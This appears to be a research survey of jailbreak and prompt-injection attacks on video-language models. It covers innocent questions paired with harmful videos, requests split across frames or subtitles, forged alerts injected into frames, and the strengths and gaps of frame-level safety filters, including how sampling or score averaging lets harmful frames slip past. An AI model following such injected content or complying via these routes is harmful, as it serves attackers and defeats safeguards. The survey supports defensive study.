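The closest test of commercial models from 2026 concerns a different kind of harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, made short videos in which every scene is harmless but the sequence carries a harmful meaning, such as a racist comparison. In a study with 20 participants, people judged 96% of these videos harmful when they watched them in full, and 2.5% when they saw only the separate scenes. The models did much worse:

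| Model | Detected with a general question | Detected with the safety policy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% |

All three correctly cleared at least 97% of the harmless videos. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of frames from 2 to 64 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and two older models. Going from 8 frames to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points, so more frames wouldn't solve this problem. The models received the relevant scenes but failed to connect them. None of these tests measured how often a current commercial system at its default settings would miss a four-second insert.

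Frame choice can matter a great deal for brief events. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested models on counting simple events, such as the bounces of a ball. Sampling more densely helped only when there were few events to count. Supplying frames centred on each event instead raised the share of exactly correct counts from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. A system that could find those moments itself would have a clear advantage, though the model still got almost a third of the counts wrong with ideal frames.

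Some newer systems try to do this by searching a video repeatedly, as Gemini's agentic mode does. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) argues for this approach because evenly spaced sampling can skip important frames and fills the input with irrelevant ones. Repeated searching should help if the question names the harm. If the user only wants a summary, the system has little reason to look for an insert unrelated to the rest of the video. *SCOUT* (2026) adds that most such systems, after selecting a segment, mainly examine its surroundings and don't go back to search elsewhere.

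Cao and colleagues left these systems out of the PoisonVID tests. One system they describe, VideoAgent, starts with a small set of evenly spaced frames, uses a language model to choose which segment to explore next, and then retrieves frames from that segment by their CLIP relevance scores. It could therefore miss an insert in its first pass, and a perturbation that lowers relevance scores might keep the insert out of later ones. Repeated searching gives VideoAgent more chances to find the insert, but nobody has yet measured how often it does.

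## Harmful videos paired with innocent questions, from 2025

Unlike omission attacks, which work when a model misses harmful footage, jailbreaks need the model to understand it. In one kind, the user types a question that is harmless on its own, and the video supplies the harmful part. For example, someone could show a video of a forged passport and ask how to make the item in it. A safety check on the text alone would not flag the question, and the attacker doesn't need to perturb the video.

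### The same request in two wordings

Liu and colleagues built Video-SafetyBench, released in May 2025, to measure how well pairing a harmful video with an innocent question works as an attack. It contains 1,132 synthetic ten-second videos covering 13 categories of harm, such as violent crime, privacy and elections. Each video comes with two questions. One states the harmful request openly. In the other, a language model replaced only the harmful words with a reference to the video. Both questions ask for the same thing, so a difference in their success rates comes from the wording.

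The researchers tested 24 models, seven of them commercial, with 16 frames per video, and used their own judge, RJScore. On average, the attack succeeded 39.1% of the time with harmful questions and 67.2% with innocent ones. It succeeded more often with innocent questions on all 24 models, though the rates varied widely. The table shows seven of the models, including those with the lowest and highest rates in each column.

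| Model | Harmful question | Innocent question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 19.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.9% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 25.4% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 77.7% | 84.5% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 64.1% | 86.5% |

Qwen-VL-Max has the largest gap, at 53 points. It refuses most openly harmful requests, but innocent wording removes most of that protection. LLaVA-Video-7B has a small gap because it complies with most requests however the user words them. Liu and colleagues think the models inherit their refusals from the text-based safety training of the underlying language model.

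The category for legal, medical and financial advice given without professional review inflates the lowest success rates, because many models don't treat such advice as forbidden. Judging by the published rates, 59 of the 88 successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with harmful questions were in this category. Without it, attacks on that model would succeed 2.8% of the time with harmful questions and 14.8% of the time with innocent ones, about five times as often. The averages for all 24 models would hardly change, at about 36% and 66%.

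The judge also makes more mistakes on some models than on others. RJScore wrongly flagged 33.5% of LLaVA-Video-72B's harmless answers but only 4.5% of GPT-4o's. The paper attributes this to LLaVA-Video-72B's fuller answers, which are harder to judge than refusals. If the same error rates hold across the whole benchmark, LLaVA-Video-72B's true rates are about 54% and 75%, rather than the published 67.0% and 79.9%. GPT-4o's would fall by only three or four points. The correction widens the gap between the two wordings for both models, so judging errors don't explain that gap.

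### Larger models are no safer

Video-SafetyBench tests five families of open models in more than one size. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, with parameter counts in billions.

| Family | Sizes | Harmful question | Innocent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 and 72 | 35.2% → 41.3% | 68.7% → 74.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 and 72 | 51.3% → 44.6% | 78.9% → 83.3% |
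| InternVL2.5 | 8 and 78 | 29.5% → 28.4% | 67.8% → 68.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 and 72 | 55.7% → 61.4% | 79.2% → 80.7% |
| LLaVA-Video | 7 and 72 | 77.7% → 67.0% | 84.5% → 79.9% |

The larger model was safer in three families and less safe in two when the questions were harmful, but less safe in four when they were innocent, although the difference for InternVL2.5 is negligible. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models comply more readily because they follow complicated instructions better. The results would also fit larger models being better at working out what "the item in the video" refers to, which this jailbreak depends on. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026), which joins several clips into one video, also found that safety did not consistently improve with size.

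### From 1 frame to 64

To test how much video contributes to the attack, Liu and colleagues varied the number of sampled frames on four large models from 1, in effect a still image, to 64. With innocent questions, the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose almost steadily from 66.9% at one frame to 77.2% at 64. The biggest increase was on LLaVA-Video-72B with harmful questions, from 52.0% to 72.0%. On average, video raised the success rate by 8.6 points over a single image.

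With one frame, attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached 87% of their success rate with 64 frames, so most of the weakness is already present with still images. The videos may exaggerate this, because the researchers made them by choosing a still picture to convey the harmful request and adding movement with a video generator. A single frame from such a video probably shows the important object, while in real footage the harm may lie in an action that takes several seconds.

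It is less obvious why more frames help the attacker. Sampling 64 frames from a ten-second video takes one about every 0.16 seconds, so most frames add little information to their neighbours. LLaVA-Video-72B's 20-point increase is even harder to attribute to better understanding of the video, because the harmful question already states the whole request. A long run of visual tokens may make a model less likely to refuse, whatever the frames show. Repeating the test with harmless videos would help settle this.

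If the number of tokens is the cause, long videos could be considerably more dangerous. Current products process hundreds or thousands of frames, and a test on ten-second clips with at most 64 frames can't show whether the increase continues that far.

### Failing to see the harm, or failing to act on it

A model could give a harmful answer to an innocent question because it doesn't recognise the harm in the video, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. Better vision would help with the first problem but might worsen the second. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which is responsible by testing six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,020 video samples from Video-SafetyBench and two other benchmarks, using eight frames per video.

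They asked each question with and without its video, which gives four conditions. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer "harmful", "refusal" or "safe", where "safe" means a harmless answer that isn't a refusal. The table shows the averages over the six models.

| Input | Harmful (attack success) | Refusal | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question, no video | 14.2% | 77.0% | 8.8% |
| Innocent question, no video | 12.4% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
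| Harmful question with video | 35.84% | 53.05% | 11.1% |
| Innocent question with video | 48.33% | 14.22% | 37.4% |

With the video present, replacing a harmful question with an innocent one cut refusals by 39 percentage points but raised attack success by only 12.5. Most of the answers that replaced refusals were safe, so the fall in refusals overstates the added danger. Even without the video, the innocent questions led to harmful answers 12.4% of the time, presumably because some of them reveal the topic.

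More surprisingly, adding a harmful video to a harmful question raised the attack success rate from 14.2% to 35.84%, even though the video gives the model more evidence that it should refuse. This agrees with the frame test, in which more frames made LLaVA-Video-72B more likely to comply with openly harmful requests. But none of the four conditions uses a harmless video, so they can't show whether the video's content or simply its presence weakens the refusals.

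MiniCPM-V-4.5 is an exception to the main result. The attack succeeded against it 64.2% of the time with harmful questions and 55.2% with innocent ones. Refusals still fell from 24.0% to 2.9%, but safe answers rose by more than refusals fell. The model refused 73.2% of harmful questions when they came without a video, so adding a video removes much of its protection even when the request is explicit. InternVideo2.5 is nearly a second exception, because the innocent wording raised the attack's success rate by only two points.

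These rates aren't comparable with those from Video-SafetyBench because the two studies used different judges, numbers of frames and sets of videos. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with innocent questions, Liu and colleagues report 68.7% and Zhang and colleagues report 42.7%.

### Recognising a scene and recognising its purpose

Zhang and colleagues report that the six models recognised harmful video content with more than 81% accuracy. That figure measures how well the models identified four details of each scene: whether it is indoors or outdoors, whether a weapon is visible, whether people are in physical contact, and how many people are present. A model could get all four right for a video of someone forging a passport (indoors, no weapon, no contact, one person) without recognising anything harmful in it.

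Even the weapon result is weaker than its accuracy of 96% to 98% suggests. The macro-F1 score, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, was only 0.73 to 0.81, so the models evidently did worse on the rarer labels. If most of the videos show no weapon, the rarer labels are the important ones, because they mark the videos that do.

A test in the paper's appendix is much better evidence. It checked whether each model could identify the harmful intent in 300 videos from Video-SafetyBench. An answer counted if it at least partly matched a reference explanation. The next table compares the results with the attack success rates.

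| Model | Scene details correct | Intent recognised | Success, harmful question | Success, innocent question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.8% | 82.3% | 33.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3% | 86.0% | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.5% | 89.3% | 35.7% | 49.1% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 95.0% | 92.7% | 34.0% | 36.1% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 81.1% | 93.7% | 64.2% | 55.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 88.5% | 95.7% | 20.2% | 47.8% |

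The two MiniCPM models have the lowest scores for scene details and the highest for intent. MiniCPM-V-4.5 did worst on scene details mainly because it counted people correctly only 39% of the time. Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the best video summaries but had the highest attack success rate with innocent questions, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a sign that understanding doesn't protect a model. However, it also recognised intent least often. Six models are too few to establish a trend for either measure.

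The models recognised the intent in 89.94% of cases overall. If the 300 videos are typical, the models fail to recognise it about 10% of the time. Even if every such failure led to a successful attack, these failures would account for only about 10 of the 48 percentage points of attack success with innocent questions. Most of the harmful answers must therefore concern videos whose purpose the model can identify when asked.

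The intent test used a separate prompt, so a model that can explain a video's harmful purpose when asked might still not consider that purpose while answering an innocent question. The failure would then occur somewhere between perceiving the video and refusing the request, but the test can't show where.

The result also applies only to short videos that are harmful throughout. In a long video, a model may miss some harmful scenes, as in the omission study, and fail to act on others that it recognises. But missing the harmful scene usually prevents this jailbreak, because the model then can't identify what the innocent question refers to. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a short video.

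### Measuring the tendency to refuse

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a sign of refusal inside the models. At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read so far as a vector, called a hidden state. The researchers collected these vectors for text and image inputs that a model had refused and for others that it hadn't. The refusal direction at layer ℓ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

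w_ℓ = (μ_refusal − μ_other) / ‖μ_refusal − μ_other‖₂

For a new input with hidden state h_ℓ, the refusal score is the dot product h_ℓ · w_ℓ. The score is higher when the hidden state lies further in the direction typical of refusals. The researchers averaged the score over the four layers that best separated refusals from other answers.

A separate check supports the method. Directions learned from text and images also distinguished refusals from other answers when the input was a video, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.96. Random directions did worse, but by less than one might expect. The best 5% had AUCs above a threshold that ranged from 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model.

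In all six models, a harmful video with an innocent question produced a lower average score than a harmful question without a video. Zhang and colleagues conclude that harmful footage triggers a weaker tendency to refuse than harmful text does. The comparison assumes that scores mean the same thing with and without a video, which the results for InternVL3.5-8B call into question:

| Input | Average refusal score | Refusals |
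|---|---|---|
| Innocent question, no video | −19.29 | 35.5% |
| Harmful question, no video | 3.69 | 82.7% |
| Innocent question with video | −0.16 | 10.1% |
| Harmful question with video | 30.15 | 53.1% |

Adding a video raised the score for both questions while the model refused less often, so the video seems to shift the hidden states for reasons unrelated to refusal. (Some refusals of the innocent question without a video may just be the model objecting that there is no video.) Comparing only the two video conditions avoids this problem. The innocent question again had the lower score in all six models, but this mostly confirms that the wording of the question has a strong effect, which the refusal rates already show.

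More direct evidence also supports the diagnosis. Instructing the models to describe the visual evidence before deciding whether to answer greatly reduced the number of harmful answers, which suggests that they can use that evidence. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Evidence, Decoupled Decisions*, found a similar gap in five open video-language models, which could identify harmful written requests in a frame but still complied with them.

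### Current commercial models

The commercial models in Video-SafetyBench date from early 2025 or earlier, and V-DEAL covers only open models. Neither study gives a success rate for the models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell now.

Developers' own safety tests could fill this gap, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card for a system that accepts video, gives no safety results for video. Its table of automated safety tests covers text, multilingual text and questions about images. The image result shows only that there was no change from the previous version, not how often the model gives unsafe answers. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a separate card for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, so the Flash card doesn't show what Google has tested on that model.

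The most recent outside results come from a different attack, in which Cui, Wang and colleagues (*MMA-SafetyBench*, 2026) gave models harmless tasks and placed forged system alerts in what the models saw. In the 191 video tasks, the alert appeared in the last frame the model retrieved, and the attack succeeded if the model's answer followed the alert. For the second column of results, the prompt no longer told models to trust urgent or official-looking messages and told them to treat what they saw as evidence.

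| Model | Original prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.0% | 50.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 47.1% | 39.8% |

Across nine models, the average success rate with the original prompt was 69.2% on video and 48.9% on documents. These figures can't replace a test with innocent questions, because the user here wants nothing harmful and the attacker only needs the model to follow a false instruction. But they show that late-2025 commercial models were still poor at deciding how much authority to give to what appears in a video.

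*Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* is closer to the original attack. It found that Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini were also susceptible when the video contained more clips.

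## Harmful requests placed in segments or spread across frames, 2025 to 2026

A jailbreak video can show a written request in every frame, confine it to one segment, or spread it over several frames. Several teams report that these arrangements weaken a model's refusals. If so, safety tests on still images would understate the risk. Most of the teams' comparisons also change something else, such as the wording of the request or the number of attempts.

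### VideoJail and its reruns

In *VideoJail*, a workshop paper at the AI conference ICLR, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a video generator to amplify the harmful content of an image. The video also contains the malicious request, and the typed prompt directs the model's attention to it. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on LLaVA-Video and 96.0% on Qwen2-VL. Because some commercial models detect harmful pictures, the researchers made a second version that presents the request in fragments, like a jigsaw puzzle. It succeeded 92.1% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

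Later teams usually got lower success rates. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues ran the jigsaw version on five models. Its success rate was 20% to 23% on three of them, 2.1% on Qwen2-VL and 0.3% on VideoLLaMA2. They attribute this to some models being bad at puzzles. In *SceneJail* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested VideoJail on eight models with HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests, and found that it succeeded 53% of the time on average. The rate was above 80% on two small open models but only about 24% on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

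*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) reports stronger results for VideoJail, with both versions harder for models to resist than two image attacks converted to video. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.2% against the jigsaw version and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.0%, on a scale where a higher score apparently means a safer model.

### Repeating the same image

The simplest way to test whether video matters is to repeat one harmful image. Wang and colleagues did this with FigStep, a typographic attack for still images in which the request appears as the heading of an unfinished list. They repeated each image four times to make a four-second video. They tested 2,000 requests on three open models and 160 on GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

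Repetition raised FigStep's success rate on all five models, but other image attacks gained little or nothing from it. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Attack | One image | Same image repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request with a clean image | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Generated picture related to the request | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Written text related to the request | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Generated picture and written text | 24.0% | 22.7% |
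| Adversarial perturbation | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| FigStep | 25.9% | 28.6% |

The average success rate across all six attacks barely changed, rising from 13.6% to 13.7%. On Gemini, repetition cut the success rate from 15.0% to 8.8% for the attack that combines a picture with text. Wang and colleagues present these results as evidence that video is the weaker input, but only FigStep's success rate increased consistently.

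They attribute FigStep's increase to how the model represents the input. They wrote a harmless version of each of 160 harmful requests and measured the cosine similarity between the model's final-layer representations of each pair. They also measured the probability that the answer would open with one of eight refusal phrases. The model was less likely to refuse a harmful request when the request's representation was closer to that of its harmless version, and repeating the image brought the two representations closer.

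The correlation was strong on Qwen2.5-VL (0.85 in absolute value for single images and 0.83 for repeated ones) and weaker on Qwen2-VL (0.68 and 0.56). Differences in severity could produce much of this correlation, so it doesn't establish that closeness causes compliance. A mildly harmful request needs little rewriting to become harmless, so the two versions will be similar, and a model is also less likely to refuse a mild request.

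### Varying the wording from frame to frame

Wang and colleagues then replaced the identical frames with differently worded versions of the request. Their attack generates 30 rewordings as text frames, along with 30 harmless questions on the same subject. It pairs the two sets by visual similarity and keeps the four harmful frames most similar to their harmless partners, as measured by CLIP. The average success rate was 36.4%. In a separate test, two models were more likely to classify varied frames than repeated frames as a video. The researchers take this as a sign that varied frames avoid safety training meant for images.

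The supplement to *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* separates variety from closeness to harmless content, using Qwen2.5-VL:

| Video or image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| FigStep, one image | 24.3% |
| FigStep, repeated image | 25.0% |
| Reworded frames chosen at random | 35.6% |
| Reworded frames closest to harmless ones | 38.8% |

Rewording accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing frames close to harmless ones adds only three points. But the random version probably kept the new attack's typed instructions to combine the frames and give detailed answers, so some of the 10.6-point gain may come from those instructions. Repeating a single reworded frame with the same instructions would show how much variety contributes.

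The choice of judge also affects the results. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the varied frames beat the repeated FigStep image by 10.0 points on Qwen2-VL and 7.7 on Qwen2.5-VL. With GPT-4o-mini, the lead shrank to 3.7 and 1.9 points. Pan and colleagues reran the comparison with a different judge and set of requests, and FigStep did better than the varied frames on three of five models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FigStep succeeded 85% of the time and the varied frames 22%.

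The attack also works when the text is overlaid on ordinary footage instead of a blank background. On Qwen2.5-VL, the varied frames succeeded 38.8% of the time with opaque text and 31.9% of the time with text at 20% opacity.

### Adding more clips

In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated a video for each of 1,460 harmful requests, using four two-second clips showing different scenes. They made two versions of each video, for a total of 2,920. One has the request written at the bottom, and the other has no text, so the user types the request. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

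The next table shows how the success rate changed when the researchers increased the number of clips from one to four.

| Model | Typed request | Request written in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.75% → 68.70% | 69.0% → 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.7% → 81.1% | 79.8% → 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.7% → 57.6% | 74.5% → 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.5% → 57.4% | 72.4% → 73.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.9% → 64.0% | 63.8% → 67.6% |
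| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.2% → 58.1% | 64.0% → 65.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.0% → 62.7% | 64.1% → 67.1% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 66.6% → 66.9% | 49.9% → 50.7% |

Every success rate rose, but several increases are small enough to be due to chance. With typed requests, the rate rose by eight points on average, with the largest increases on the three Qwen2.5-VL models and InternVL3.5-8B. When the request was in the video, the rate rose by more than four points only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. By category, the increases were largest for illegal activity, where the average success rate with typed requests rose from 43% to 63%, and hate speech, where it rose from 23% to 41%.

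The results for commercial models are even weaker. When the request was in the video, going from one clip to five raised the attack success rate from 34.3% to 41.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 26.2% to 23.3% on GPT-5-mini. When the request was typed, the rate rose by less than two percentage points on both models.

A four-clip video is also longer than a one-clip video and has more frames, so Kang and colleagues tested two other videos with the request written in them. The first repeated a single clip, and the second showed only the request, unchanged throughout. The table compares them at the length of four clips.

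| Model | One clip, shown once | Four different clips | One clip, repeated | Unchanging text image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.0% | 80.3% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4% | 73.2% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 64.9% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 49.9% | 50.7% | 28.4% | 39.5% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that variety weakens safety because four different clips beat one repeated clip on every model. But on three of the models, a single clip shown once did almost as well as four different ones, though it has no more variety than the same clip repeated. Repetition evidently lowered the success rate, by about 18 to 22 points on these models, so the large gap between the second and third columns doesn't measure the benefit of variety. Repeating a still image had no such effect, and the paper doesn't explain why repeating a clip did.

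Moving footage also wasn't necessary on Qwen3-VL-8B or InternVL3.5-8B, where a still image of the text worked as well as four clips of related scenes. The evidence that varied clips help comes mainly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where four clips did better than a single clip and both controls.

Kang and colleagues also report that adding clips moves a model's internal representation from a harmful region towards a harmless one. They defined the harmful region using only inputs the model had refused, so the shift may simply be another sign that the model is less likely to refuse.

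### The timing of subtitles

*TempJail* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies when text appears in a video and for how long. Its five-second videos show subtitles of a conversation that leads up to the harmful request. Another language model writes the conversation in advance, as five questions and answers.

The first experiment compared subtitles at the start, middle and end of a video with a white background. The next table gives success rates on Qwen3-VL-Plus for 50 HADES requests, averaged over different subtitle durations.

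| Subtitles | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 41.2% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Unrelated conversation, then request | 39.0% | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| Related conversation, then request | 58.5% | 62.5% | 56.5% |

A related conversation raised the success rate by 12 to 19 percentage points, while position changed it by at most seven. With only 50 requests, the position differences could be chance. Duration had little effect. When the request appeared alone at the start of the video, the rate stayed between 38% and 44% whether the request was on screen for one second or five.

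The full attack keeps the subtitles on screen throughout the video and searches for the best way to divide the time among them. It tries up to 30 divisions per request, in three rounds of ten, and uses the scores of earlier attempts to choose later ones. On GPT-5, the average success rate over two sets of requests was 11% with equal timing and 71% after the search. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose from 81% to 92%. An attack counts as successful if at least one of five answers is harmful, which inflates the rates compared with studies that count a single answer.

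The search gives the attack many more chances to succeed. If each division had an independent 4% chance of working, 30 attempts would produce at least one success 71% of the time. Because the models' answers were nearly deterministic, a division that worked once would probably work again in the final test. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain on GPT-5 to timing alone, but the equal-timing version had no search. A fairer control would also give that version 30 attempts, with some other small change each time, such as the position of the text on the screen.

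Timing seems to have some effect. On Qwen3-VL-32B, one random division raised the success rate from 52% to 68% without any search. But Zhou and colleagues don't describe what successful timings have in common, so it is unclear whether models share a weakness to a particular arrangement or just respond unpredictably to small changes.

The moving background adds little once the attack has optimised the timing. Replacing it with plain white lowered the average success rate across four models by two or three points, and on GPT-5 the attack worked better with the white background (78%, compared with about 71%).

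### Splitting one request across frames

If each frame contains only part of the request, a check on single frames may find nothing to block. SceneJail tests this by generating a five-second scene with a document, screen or whiteboard and placing the request on it. In one version the full request is always visible, and in the other, five successive frames each show a fifth of it.

Splitting the request made little difference to the success rate. On HADES, the average over eight models was 91.5% for the full request and 89.4% for the split one. On SafeBench, another set of requests, the rates were 78.9% and 76.6%. The split version succeeded slightly more often than the full one on both commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With an image filter added, the split version still succeeded 72.3% of the time. The models can evidently reassemble a request from successive frames and answer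 it.

The evidence that the surrounding scene matters is less clear. Chen and colleagues report an average success rate on three models of 39.5% for a white background, 69.3% for random scenes and 94.3% for scenes chosen to suit the request. The three white-background results match the paper's results for a repeated FigStep image to two decimal places, so they may come from that simpler attack rather than from a version of SceneJail that differs only in its background. The comparison between random and chosen scenes is more convincing because both versions allowed five scenes and up to five prompts for each.

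Pan and colleagues give each frame a different role instead of splitting up the words of the request. Two frames set up a harmless task of completing records, and a third contains the harmful request as an entry in one of the records. The attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time on four open models and 38% on a fifth. The same requests succeeded at most 10% of the time when typed. Pan and colleagues didn't test the content of all three frames in a single image, so it's unclear whether the sequence matters or the disguise alone is enough.

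### A short segment in a long video

An attacker could place a harmful request in a few seconds of otherwise harmless footage, but there is little evidence on how well this works in long videos. The multi-clip, subtitle and SceneJail videos last ten seconds at most. Cao and colleagues studied short harmful segments in ordinary videos but left the safety of models designed for long videos to future work. Only the subtitle study directly tested position, comparing the start, middle and end of five-second videos.

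*Prompt injection* is a related attack in which someone other than the user puts instructions in the material the model processes. *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) inserts a clip of white text on a black background at an arbitrary point in a video. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask and, unlike a user attempting a jailbreak, can't tell the model to look for the text. The attack succeeds if the model even partly follows the inserted instruction.

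Sampling gaps help an uploader hide harmful footage, but they hinder both of these attacks because the model must receive the text. Splitting the request makes a jailbreak depend even more on the sampling rate. Suppose five parts appear in a row for one second each. A 960-frame cap on an hour of video implies one frame every 3.75 seconds, so the model will receive only one or two of the parts. Each part would have to stay on screen for at least 3.75 seconds to guarantee that the model receives them all. With 32 frames for the whole hour, each part would need almost two minutes.

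Length can also help the attacker if a safety check averages its evidence over frames. Pan and colleagues found that such a check detected a harmful frame on its own but missed it when they added harmless frames. If the harmful frame has a score of s\*, each of the other K − 1 frames has a score of s_b, and the check flags averages above τ, it misses the harmful frame once

K > (s\* − s_b) / (τ − s_b)

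Averaging scores across frames can hide a harmful frame. If one harmful frame scores 0.9 and four harmless frames score 0.1 each, the average is 0.26, which is below a threshold of 0.3. Using the highest score instead avoids this problem if the sampler picks the harmful frame, but it doesn't help when a request is split into parts that all look harmless.

The calculation applies to a separate check, not to the model's own refusals. Liu and colleagues' frame-count test suggests that more frames may also make a model less likely to refuse. In Kang and colleagues' tests, however, doubling the sampling rate from four to eight frames per second had almost no effect. Neither result shows what hundreds of harmless frames would do.

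### Is video weaker than images?

The best evidence that the video format itself contributes to the attack's success comes from a comparison by Kang and colleagues. They extracted the frames from their four-clip videos and submitted them as 32 separate images. On all four models they tested, the attack's success rate was 15 to 30 points lower with the images than with the video.

The table compares this with the two studies that repeated a FigStep image. Each cell gives the average success rate with images, then the rate with video.

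| Test | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, 32 frames | 47.0% → 67.3% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, HADES | 43.0% → 53.2% | 13.9% → 15.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, SafeBench | 32.5% → 40.2% | 24.0% → 21.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 30.9% → 33.2% | 18.5% → 21.9% |

Video made the attacks more effective on the open models, sometimes by a large margin. The commercial models showed no consistent difference. In Chen and colleagues' tests, both commercial models were slightly more vulnerable to video on HADES and slightly less vulnerable on SafeBench. These averages cover only two commercial models per study, none from the newest generation.

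Even against open models, video attacks don't always work better than image attacks. When Kang and colleagues repeated a single clip, the video succeeded slightly less often than the separate images on three of the four models. Most of the image attacks that Wang and colleagues converted to video were also no more successful on average.

The comparisons don't show why video is weaker when it is. Wang and colleagues suggest that models get less safety training on video than on images, which is plausible but which their experiments don't test. A model may also give a video frame fewer visual tokens than a still image, so the two versions can differ in detail. Kang and colleagues' rates count only fully harmful answers, so they can't distinguish a model that refused from one that misread the text. (They nevertheless use the difference as the basis for a defence that checks a frame as an image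 first.)

Video input is therefore a weakness in some open models, but not in video-language models generally. Motion and varied scenes explain little of this weakness, since a video showing one unchanging picture of the request often works just as well. Safe behaviour on images is poor evidence that an open model will behave safely on video, even when the video contains the same pictures.

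## Checking frames and clips before the model answers, 2024 to 2026

The simplest frame-level guard shows the model a single frame from the video first, which helps if the model refuses a harmful picture more readily than a video that contains it. This check takes little compute, and any model that judges images can do it. A video guardrail takes more compute because it reads many frames together, but it can in principle recognise harm that unfolds over several frames. Both guards run outside the model, so an operator can add them to a model it can't retrain.

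### One random frame

In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang and colleagues tested a filter that picks one frame at random and asks the target model to look for text or objects that suggest harm. If the model answers "I'm sorry", the system blocks the video. Otherwise, the model receives the whole video.

They compared the filter with two defences that only add a safety instruction to the prompt, using their four-clip videos with the harmful request written at the bottom. The table gives attack success rates.

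| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | LLaVA-Video-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.27% | 73.15% | 65.27% | 50.68% | 67.34% |
| Safety prompt | 70.48% | 57.05% | 33.01% | 50.62% | 52.79% |
| AdaShield prompt | 73.49% | 15.68% | 23.01% | 5.62% | 29.45% |
| One-frame filter | 33.63% | 0.62% | 29.66% | 5.55% | 17.37% |

Much of the filter's lead over AdaShield comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without that model, the averages are 11.9% for the filter and 14.8% for AdaShield, and AdaShield did better on InternVL3.5-8B. The two defenses use similar instructions, but on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AdaShield's barely helped when the model received the video, while the filter's cut the success rate by more than half when the model first judged a single frame.

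The paper reports no test on harmless videos. This is a serious gap because a filter that blocked everything would also bring the success rate to zero. Qwen3-VL-8B's 0.62% could reflect accurate detection or a tendency to apologise whatever the input. The filter's prompt also includes the user's typed instruction, which used the same jailbreak wording in every test, so the model may have reacted partly to that wording rather than only to the frame.

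The videos suit this filter unusually well because they last only eight seconds and show the full request throughout, so any random frame contains it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model recognises a harmful frame, but not whether the filter can find one. When SceneJail put only part of the request's text in each frame, the attack usually succeeded despite an image filter.

### How many frames a long video needs

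Suppose a harmful segment lasts c seconds in a video of T seconds. If a guard checks n frames, each chosen independently at random, the chance that at least one falls in the segment is

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − c/T)ⁿ

A frame chosen at random from a two-minute video has a 3.3% chance of falling within a given 4-second segment. Kang and colleagues' filter stopped about 74% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If it judged one random frame from this longer video equally well, it would stop only about 2.5% of such attacks confined to that segment.

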